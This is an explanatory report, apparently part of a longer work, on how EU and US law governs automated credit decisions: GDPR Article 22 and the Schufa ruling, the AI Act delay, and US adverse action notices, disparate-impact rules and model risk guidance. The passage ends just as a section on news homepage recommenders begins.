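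Article 22 did not make clear whether people had to invoke this right or whether organisations had to respect it without being asked. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU chose the second reading, under which the article is a prohibition in principle. Most people who apply for a loan have never heard of Article 22, so a right they had to invoke would have protected very few of them.

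### How the court turned a score into a decision

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after Schufa had supplied negative information about her. She asked Schufa for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

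OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

On the first of the three conditions, the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and allows a decision to include a "measure" that affects someone. The second condition was undisputed because Schufa's software produced the score automatically from personal data.

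The third condition depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was insufficient, so the score had at least a significant effect on the applicant. Since all three conditions held, the score itself was an automated decision made by Schufa.

The court supported this reading by pointing to a gap in protection that would otherwise arise. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally would not know how Schufa had calculated the score. Two companies that split the work this way could leave the applicant with nobody who was both required and able to explain the result. The argument is strong, and it holds even if nobody designed the arrangement to avoid the law.

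Schufa therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court found only one possible basis in German law, Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. That provision sets conditions for using a score, such as calculating it with a scientifically recognised statistical method, and bars scores that rely only on address data. The court seriously doubted that the provision qualified, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that any national law permitting automated decisions must also respect the GDPR's general rules, including those on accuracy and on lawful grounds for using personal data.

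### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The Court of Justice of the EU did not define "draws strongly". It also wrote that the score played a "determining role", and it relied on the finding that a low score nearly always led to refusal. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores is probably close to what the court had in mind, but the judgment gives much less guidance for a bank that refuses 70.

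The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of reliance on the score. An analyst who examines every file independently might also refuse 98 of the 100, if people with low scores are poor risks. Comparing applicants with similar finances but different scores would be a better test, as would having the analyst judge each file before seeing the score. If the decisions barely change when the score does, the bank is not drawing strongly on it. Banks have the data to compare applicants this way, but applicants and credit agencies do not.

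The same credit score may be an automated decision when one lender uses it and only information when another does. A credit agency cannot tell which from its own records, so it has to ask the lenders, who have an interest in answering that their staff make the decisions.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to decisions made within banks. Züger and colleagues read it as covering any process in which a person merely accepts a system's recommendation. This reading fits the purpose of Article 22 but goes somewhat beyond what the court decided. The automated decision in the case was Schufa's score, produced without human involvement, and the court stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection where three parties are involved. If a bank's own software recommends rejecting an application and an employee confirms this without reviewing it, there are only two parties, and the bank can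 explain its own rules. A court would probably still find that the employee's confirmation does not count as meaningful human involvement, as European regulators do in their guidance, but it would have to extend the ruling's reasoning.

The bank has a better defence in yellow cases, because an analyst who considers extra criteria and often departs from the score is probably making a human decision. Article 22 does not require that decision to be right. An applicant whom an analyst rejects out of prejudice against "sector X" therefore has less protection under Article 22 than one whom software rejects correctly. Discrimination law may still help the first applicant, but only if the prejudice concerns a characteristic that the law protects.

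### Explanations and trade secrets

Anyone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Schufa had treated its weightings as secret. In February 2025, a case from Austria settled how much an agency must reveal, which the 2023 judgment had left open.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer spent years trying to find out why. In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that the scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A general description of credit scoring is not enough, and neither is a complicated formula, since most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company could tell the customer how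 far different data would have changed the result.

From such an explanation, the man with the severance pay might learn that the system recorded his income as zero and that a monthly income of €2,000 would have turned the light green. He could then see the problem at once and send the bank his pension notice. A list of every variable in the model would be less useful to him. Such explanations could improve accuracy more than those researchers have given to reviewers in experiments, because applicants know things about their own lives that reviewers do not.

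Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The court ruled that a company may not decide for itself to withhold information on that ground. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides what the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would endanger a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule. This seems a fair compromise, although the process is slow and few people will go to court over a phone contract.

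Züger and colleagues report that banking experts thought consumers knew too little about credit criteria, both in general and in their own case, and that many of the experts wanted more transparency. The researchers cite the Austrian ruling in support. But the right to an explanation depends on the decision being automated. If a bank shows that an analyst really made the decision, the applicant may lose the right to learn how the score worked, even if the score influenced the analyst. US lenders, by contrast, must give their main reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a machine made the decision.

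The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, narrows this gap. Its right to human intervention applies whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages, so the parents on parental leave would have had to rely on other rules for their home loan.

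### Two enforcement cases and a simpler score

Authorities in both countries have begun to act on these rules. In 2025, Austria's data protection authority issued an order against KSV1870, a credit agency in Vienna, over a case in which a customer had received a rejection within about a minute. Speed is useful evidence because applicants can observe it without access to the bank's or agency's files. Nobody can seriously review an application in a minute, especially one with unusual circumstances. A slow refusal does not prove that a person reviewed the application, however, since a company could delay its automatic refusals by two days to make them look considered.

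Also in 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining why its software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit records. The customers had asked for the reasons. The fine did not establish that automated refusals are unlawful in themselves, but the case shows why applicants need an explanation to challenge one. People with good credit are the most likely to suspect a mistake, and they cannot show where it lies without knowing the reasons for the refusal.

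A fine of half a million euros is small for a large lender. Answering every customer properly could easily cost more, so the fine alone may not lead other companies to do so. An order forbidding a scoring practice is probably a stronger incentive because it threatens the business itself.

Schufa introduced a new score in 2026. It adds up points for 12 criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest bank account and whether they have missed payments, to give a total between 100 and 999. Consumers can see their points for each criterion, so they get much of the explanation that the Austrian case requires without having to complain first. For example, a person can find out that a recent series of credit applications lowered their score, and wait before applying again.

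The reform affects only the score. Each lender still sets its own threshold and decides how much weight to give the score, and consumers can see neither. Even a score that everyone understands can be a decision under Article 22 if lenders refuse nearly everyone below a certain number. Its simplicity might encourage lenders to rely on it, although a loan officer who can see that an applicant lost points for a new bank account is better placed to disregard that loss.

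### What the AI Act adds for credit

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect financial fraud. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act applies whether a person or a machine makes the final decision, and it regulates both the system and the people who work with it.

Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement may achieve little, given that the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory model as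 often as a fair one despite a warning.

Article 26 applies to organisations, such as banks, that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs. They must also tell applicants when they use the system to make or assist decisions about them. These duties cover some of what Züger and colleagues found missing, especially an understanding of the software. The Act covers bonuses and banks' treatment of employees who make mistakes in much less detail, though both could determine whether a trained and authorised loan officer ever overrides a red light.

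Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision need only have relied on the system's output, so the right remains even if a human signed the decision. But Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right, as the new credit directive often will for consumer loans.

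A more basic problem is that many German banks' traffic-light systems may not count as AI under the AI Act. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, and managers told Züger and colleagues that their software works this way. The credit agency's score is more likely to count because it comes from statistical analysis of past borrowers, though it is debatable how simple a statistical model can be and still qualify. A bank could therefore have more duties to applicants under the Act for the score, which is only one input to its recommendation, than for the recommendation itself. The GDPR avoids this problem because it covers automated processing of any kind.

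### Military systems and recommender systems

The AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces or others use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the duties in Articles 14, 26 and 86 do not cover military targeting. EU law may therefore require software that helps refuse a €2,000 loan to have trained overseers and a means of stopping it, but it requires neither for software that proposes buildings to attack. The Act excludes military systems because national security is the responsibility of member states, which limits the EU's powers. International law still restricts what armed forces may do.

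The Act covers recommender systems but does not generally list them as high-risk. It does list systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A newspaper that orders its homepage by what readers are likely to click on does not intend to do this, even if the order affects what voters know. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the list, but the final text left them out. The EU regulates those systems mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

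### The delay to December 2027

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

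The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated in October 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that this date covers systems for access to essential services, which include credit scoring. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028.

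The regulation's preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the first standard, which covers quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A bank would have had no official standard to consult on the technical details of effective human oversight.

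Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mostly just gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus failed to fix this. For a loan applicant, though, a delay of 16 months is a real change. The delay may last longer for systems already in use, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules apply, until their design changes significantly. A lender therefore has a reason to install its scoring software before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards.

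The omnibus also weakened the Act's requirement that organisations ensure staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Organisations now only have to take measures that support such understanding. This change is for the worse if German bank employees are as confused about their software as the interviews suggest, although Article 26 separately requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

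A second amendment may help banks test for bias. Under the original Act, only developers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, and only where strictly necessary. The European Parliament and Council of the EU extended this permission to organisations that use the systems, under the same safeguards. A bank can't easily find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group if it may not record who belongs to one. The amendment removes that obstacle, although it does not require banks to test.

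### Article 22 in the second omnibus

The AI omnibus did not change Article 22, which is part of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025, in a separate Digital Omnibus on data. The proposal would have let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a lender that could easily have an employee assess an application will struggle to argue that automation was necessary for the contract.

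The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The objection is persuasive because the exception would then cover almost any loan application. Applicants could still ask for a human afterwards, but they would have to make the request themselves, and those who did not know they had this right would not use it. A supporter of the change could reply that instant decisions are cheaper and that human review does not reliably make them more accurate, which the experiments partly support. That reply is weakest for applicants with unusual circumstances, because the people who handled the severance and parental-leave cases supplied information the form had left out.

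EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have removed the Commission's proposed change to Article 22 from its compromise text. The Council then announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the German objections it describes concern cookies, not credit decisions.

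That position is not yet law. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Rudl expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect, Article 22 remains as it was when the Court of Justice ruled on Schufa's scores.

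## Credit refusals in the United States: stated reasons, discrimination tests and model checks

US law places duties on lenders rather than giving loan applicants a general right to a human decision. A lender must give its main reasons for refusing credit and must not discriminate, and bank supervisors expect banks to check that their models work. These duties apply whether or not a loan officer was involved, so a lender gains little by adding a token reviewer. Since 2025, though, federal agencies have stopped treating disparate impact as a form of credit discrimination and have loosened their expectations for model checks.

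### What a refusal notice has to contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, and section 1002.9 covers adverse action notices. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards.

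When a lender refuses credit based on a scoring system, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be factors that the system actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd. If the score neither approves nor refuses an application and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must cover both the score and the employee's assessment.

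The notice can still be quite uninformative. A lender may give "length of residence" as the reason without saying that two years was too short or that three would have been enough. The EU's highest court suggested explaining how far different data would have changed the result, which would usually be more helpful.

If a lender bases a refusal on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the credit bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. For example, if the notice gives "balances too high compared with credit limits" as a reason, an applicant whose bank never reported their credit limit has a good chance of finding the error.

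### Computing the reasons from a scorecard

Suppose a lender uses a five-factor scorecard and approves anyone with at least 205 points. An applicant scores 160. To find the reasons for refusing the applicant, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average. Under the commentary, the lender may use the average for people who scored at or just above the threshold or the average for all applicants.

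| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the threshold | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | 20 | 48 | 28 | 36 | 16 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 62 | 22 | 55 | 15 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 38 | 13 | 42 | 17 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 26 | −4 | 24 | −6 |
| Income compared with debts | 45 | 36 | −9 | 40 | −5 |
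| Total | 160 | 210 | 50 | 197 | 37 |

With the first reference, the main reason is heavy use of existing credit, followed by missed payments, while with the second it is the age of the oldest account. A lender that lists three reasons would give the same three either way, but one that lists only two would leave out missed payments under the second method. Both methods are lawful, and the commentary also allows others that give substantially similar results. It sets no number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

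### Why machine-learning models are harder to explain

In a scorecard, the points for one factor don't depend on the others. A machine-learning model can react to combinations, and then it's less obvious how much each factor contributed. Take a model that predicts the chance of default from two facts, used by a lender that refuses anyone above 10%:

| Credit use | Credit history | Predicted chance of default |
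|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 4% |
| High | Long | 8% |
| Low | Short | 5% |
| High | Short | 20% |

The refused applicant has high credit use and a short credit history, and the reference applicant has neither. The prediction for the refused applicant is 16 percentage points higher. Adding high use to the reference applicant's record raises the prediction by 4 points, but removing it from the refused applicant's record lowers the prediction by 15. Neither number is obviously the right measure of the effect of high use.

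A common solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added:

credit use = ½ × [(8 − 4) + (20 − 5)] = 9.5 points

credit history = ½ × [(5 − 4) + (20 − 8)] = 6.5 points

The two values add up to the full 16 points. For an ordinary scorecard, the same calculation gives exactly the points lost in the earlier table, so it is a natural extension of the official method. But it doesn't show that fixing either problem alone would have been enough for approval, and a notice that lists both may suggest that the applicant has to fix both.

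Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and a lender's model may have hundreds of inputs, so software usually has to use shortcuts or approximations. It also needs a replacement value for each factor it removes. If it substitutes a high income but leaves the tiny savings and low rent unchanged, the model scores a combination that few real applicants have. Two competent teams could make different choices and send the same applicant different reasons.

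A lender can check the reasons it gives for a refusal by setting the named factors to their reference values and running the model again. If the model still refuses the applicant, the notice probably omits something important. A lender could also choose a model that adds up separate effects, which would let it calculate the reasons exactly but might make the model less accurate.

### The duty that survives and the guidance that doesn't

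*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and that having an algorithm too complex for them to identify those reasons was no defence. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

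The withdrawal did not change the legal duty, because the circulars only interpreted it. ECOA still requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complicated software. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, confirms that the CFPB's later changes to Regulation B did not change the section on notices. A lender would probably still lose in court if it argued that its model could not be explained.

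Enforcement is the bigger worry because applicants can't tell when a plausible reason is wrong, so somebody with access to the model has to check. In the circulars, the federal regulator told lenders that it took this seriously.

### The adverse impact ratio

A notice explains one refusal, but it can't reveal that a lender refuses one group far more often than another. For that, a lender or regulator has to compare many decisions. The usual starting point is the adverse impact ratio:

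adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 1,440 of 2,000 white applicants (72%) and 270 of 500 Black applicants (54%), the ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate is 54 ÷ 72 = 0.75. Under US employment guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Lenders have also used that benchmark, although no credit law sets a threshold.

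The ratio of approval rates can make a large gap look small when approval rates are high. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is 0.94, yet the lender refuses the second group four times as often (8% against 2%). A sensible lender would look at the ratio of refusal rates as well.

Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages, so they have to estimate it to test for discrimination. A common method combines surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives weights of 0.008 and 0.003, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 0.008 ÷ 0.011, or about 73%. The lender then counts the applicant as 0.73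 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. Errors in these estimates can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Even before 2026, a low ratio did not by itself break the law. Under the old commentary on Regulation B, which NCLC reproduces, a lender could defend a practice that met a legitimate business need, unless that need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". Lenders therefore had a reason to look for a model that predicted default about as well but refused fewer people from the affected group.

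Such models often exist, because many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. A lender can drop or replace inputs one at a time, change the training settings, or add a penalty so that the software minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity

A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The lender uses estimated race while training the model, but the finished model doesn't need it to score anyone. An invented search might produce these results:

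| Model | Accuracy | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 0.75 |
| Alternative A | 0.777 | 0.84 |
| Alternative B | 0.755 | 0.93 |

Accuracy here means the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above one who defaults, so guessing would score 0.5. Alternative A looks like an easy choice, while B seems to give up a meaningful amount of accuracy. The old commentary gave no number for how much accuracy a lender must lose before an alternative no longer works "as well", and Upstart and its monitor failed to settle that question.

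### New York's investigation of the Apple Card

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised customer service and transparency.

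Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar outcomes. Spouses who share an income can have very different credit records, for example if one holds the cards and mortgage while the other is only an authorised user. These differences probably explain many of the complaints.

Comparing similar applicants is a good test of whether a bank treats women worse than men with the same record. It is a weaker test of disparate impact, because the record itself may disadvantage women. If a bank gives little weight to credit history as an authorised user, and most authorised users are wives, women will get lower limits on average even though men and women with identical records get the same limit. The bank would then have to justify using that factor.

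The case also exposed a gap in the notice rules. Giving a low limit to a customer who requested no particular amount and accepts the offer is generally not an "adverse action", so the bank does not have to explain its decision. Clear reasons might have resolved some of the complaints without a 16-month investigation.

### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart's lending platform uses machine-learning models that draw on borrowers' education and work history as well as ordinary credit data. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted loan enquiries for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

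Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that the model approved Black applicants at substantially lower rates than white applicants, and it searched for alternatives that would narrow the gap.

The final report ended in disagreement. Relman Colfax thought an alternative model could count as comparable if its accuracy fell within the statistical uncertainty around the current model's. Upstart did not accept this approach and did not adopt the alternative.

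If an alternative model is accepted whenever its loss falls within the margin of uncertainty, a small test sample can let through a noticeably worse model because the margin is wide. But if any measured loss is enough to reject an alternative, a chance difference can keep a more discriminatory model in use. A better rule would set the acceptable loss in dollars before the search for alternatives begins. A lender that routinely accepts slightly less accuracy for a cheaper or simpler model would struggle to justify refusing the same loss for a less discriminatory one.

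Upstart's monitor examined the lender's model and published what it found, which outsiders rarely do. But Upstart had agreed to the monitoring voluntarily, so the monitor could recommend a different model but could not require one.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its automated lending. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had used the average default rate of each applicant's college as an input. According to Campbell, that input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms.

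Campbell also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, and alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary decisions by its own staff. Human judgement does not necessarily remedy a biased model, because software trained on employees' past decisions can learn their prejudices and apply them to every later applicant.

The settlement requires Earnest to set up written policies and an oversight team for its models, test the models for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. These duties will probably matter more than the payment.

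### The April 2026 rule

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed disparate impact from Regulation B as of 21 July. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". The new text provides that ECOA contains no such test. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if somebody designed or applied them as proxies for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people. The rule followed a 2025 executive order by President Trump against disparate-impact liability. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of which opposed it.

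The CFPB's main argument is based on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the employment laws, which cover conduct that would "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA only bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional reports instead of the statute's text.

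Opponents point out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment. They also note that ECOA lets courts consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation were intentional. In 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

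Their best argument probably comes from the Fair Housing Act. Section 805 of the Act bans discrimination in home lending and, like ECOA, doesn't mention effects, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that the court barely explained this part of its ruling and relied on an older case about a statute that, unlike ECOA, has effects-based wording nearby. That answer is coherent, but it gives different meanings to two similar bans on discrimination by lenders.

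The policy dispute matters more for automated lending. Supporters of the rule argue that lenders already want to lend to everyone who will repay, and that the threat of liability discourages new methods. The CFPB also worries that lenders trying to avoid lawsuits will take race into account when they design their policies. This concern has some basis, since a search with a disparity penalty does use race during training. Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing what it feared.

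Opponents also argued that intent is hard to prove, especially with automated models. A team that adds college default rates to a model because they improve its predictions may never have thought about race, but applicants would face the same disadvantage as if the team had meant to discriminate. A rule that covers only intentional discrimination therefore misses much of the problem with software. The profit motive is at best a partial remedy, because a lender with a good enough model gains little from finding a fairer way to score a small group.

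### What remains under housing and state law

Mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans still fall under the Fair Housing Act, so lenders can face disparate-impact claims over them. NCLC notes that the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal could not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, protection now depends heavily on the state. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists Illinois as another state where courts and agencies allow such claims. A large lender that operates nationwide therefore has much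 more reason to keep testing than one that makes only car loans in a state without such a law.

Applicants can also still sue under ECOA itself. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so a judge could decide that the CFPB has misread the law. But few refused applicants know how a lender treated other applicants, and government agencies had been better able to find out. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

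### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and that the agency neither analysed the rule's costs properly nor answered the comments adequately. Two of the plaintiffs are companies (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026): BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and SolasAI, which develops software. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is among the firms representing the plaintiffs.

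The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so the rule took effect on schedule. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to a later update by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). It expects the losing side to appeal and says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

A second lawsuit followed on 29 October, when the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued in Massachusetts. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs. According to NCLC's statement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the plaintiffs also challenge two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restrict lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

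### Checking that a model works

Bank supervisors have a separate reason to care about credit models, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can lose a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, usually called SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and its version is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

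The central idea was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. These reviewers needed the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. Someone whose bonus depends on launching a model is a poor choice to test it, as is a skilled statistician whom managers ignore. Generally, the people who built or used a model were not to validate it. If validators found serious defects, the bank was to prohibit or tightly restrict the model's use until it had fixed them.

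Validation also included outcomes analysis, the comparison of predictions with what actually happened. In back-testing, the bank does this for a period whose data it did not use to build the model. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers will default, which is 200 people. If defaults are independent of each other, chance alone should keep the number between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases:

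200 ± 1.96 × √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 200 ± 27

If 260 borrowers default, the bank should investigate. The model may have left out an important factor, or the economy may have worsened. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the true range is wider than the one the formula gives. Like other checks based on repayment, back-testing also misses applicants who were refused but would have repaid.

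Between these tests, banks were to monitor their models continuously and review each one at least once a year. Monitoring included analyzing overrides. If employees overrode a model often, or if their overrides consistently improved the results, the bank was to consider rebuilding the model. Even if employees correct only a few cases, a pattern in their corrections can reveal a fault that affects thousands of applicants.

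### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but gives banks far more freedom in how they do them.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | In the FDIC's version, generally those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion |
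| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
| Use before validation | Only with documented reasons and extra controls | Possible for reasons such as an urgent business need, with greater attention to limits |
| Overrides | Track and analyse them | No specific instructions |
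| If a bank doesn't follow it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

Examiners can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. There was also a case for loosening the old guidance. The industry complained that examiners had applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. Reviewing a simple model every year may waste effort if the model hardly changes.

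The new definitions are less reassuring for refused applicants, however. The 2011 text defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", while the 2026 text refers to "adverse financial consequences". Banks now decide how closely to check a model partly by how important it is to their own business. A model for small personal loans could be immaterial to a bank with $500 billion in assets even if it determines whether thousands of people can borrow to repair their cars. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, whose appendix had covered compliance issues as well as financial safety.

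The new guidance excludes generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language-model agent that reads bank statements and recommends a refusal. It still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that estimates default risk from credit records. It also excludes simple rule-based software, which probably includes traffic-light systems like the ones German managers described.

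The agencies left out the systems that banks understand least, which is odd. They may reasonably have thought that tests designed for statistical models would not work well for language models, and they announced plans to ask banks and others for information about AI. Until the agencies issue something more specific, each bank has to choose its own controls for these systems.

Regulation B has no such exclusion. If a language-model agent refuses a loan, the lender still has to give the applicant the specific reasons. The model can generate reasons, but they may have little to do with what produced the refusal. The lender would have to test them, for example by changing the facts they mention and running the application again.

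## News homepages: editors and algorithms choosing the stories

Readers can't see which stories a homepage left out, so publishers oversee their recommender systems mainly by setting rules beforehand and measuring results afterwards. Field tests in Germany and Norway suggest that personalised rankings get somewhat more clicks from regular readers. Researchers disagree about whether those readers end up with a wider or narrower choice of news, and clicks can't show which is better.

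### How Aftenposten fills a slot

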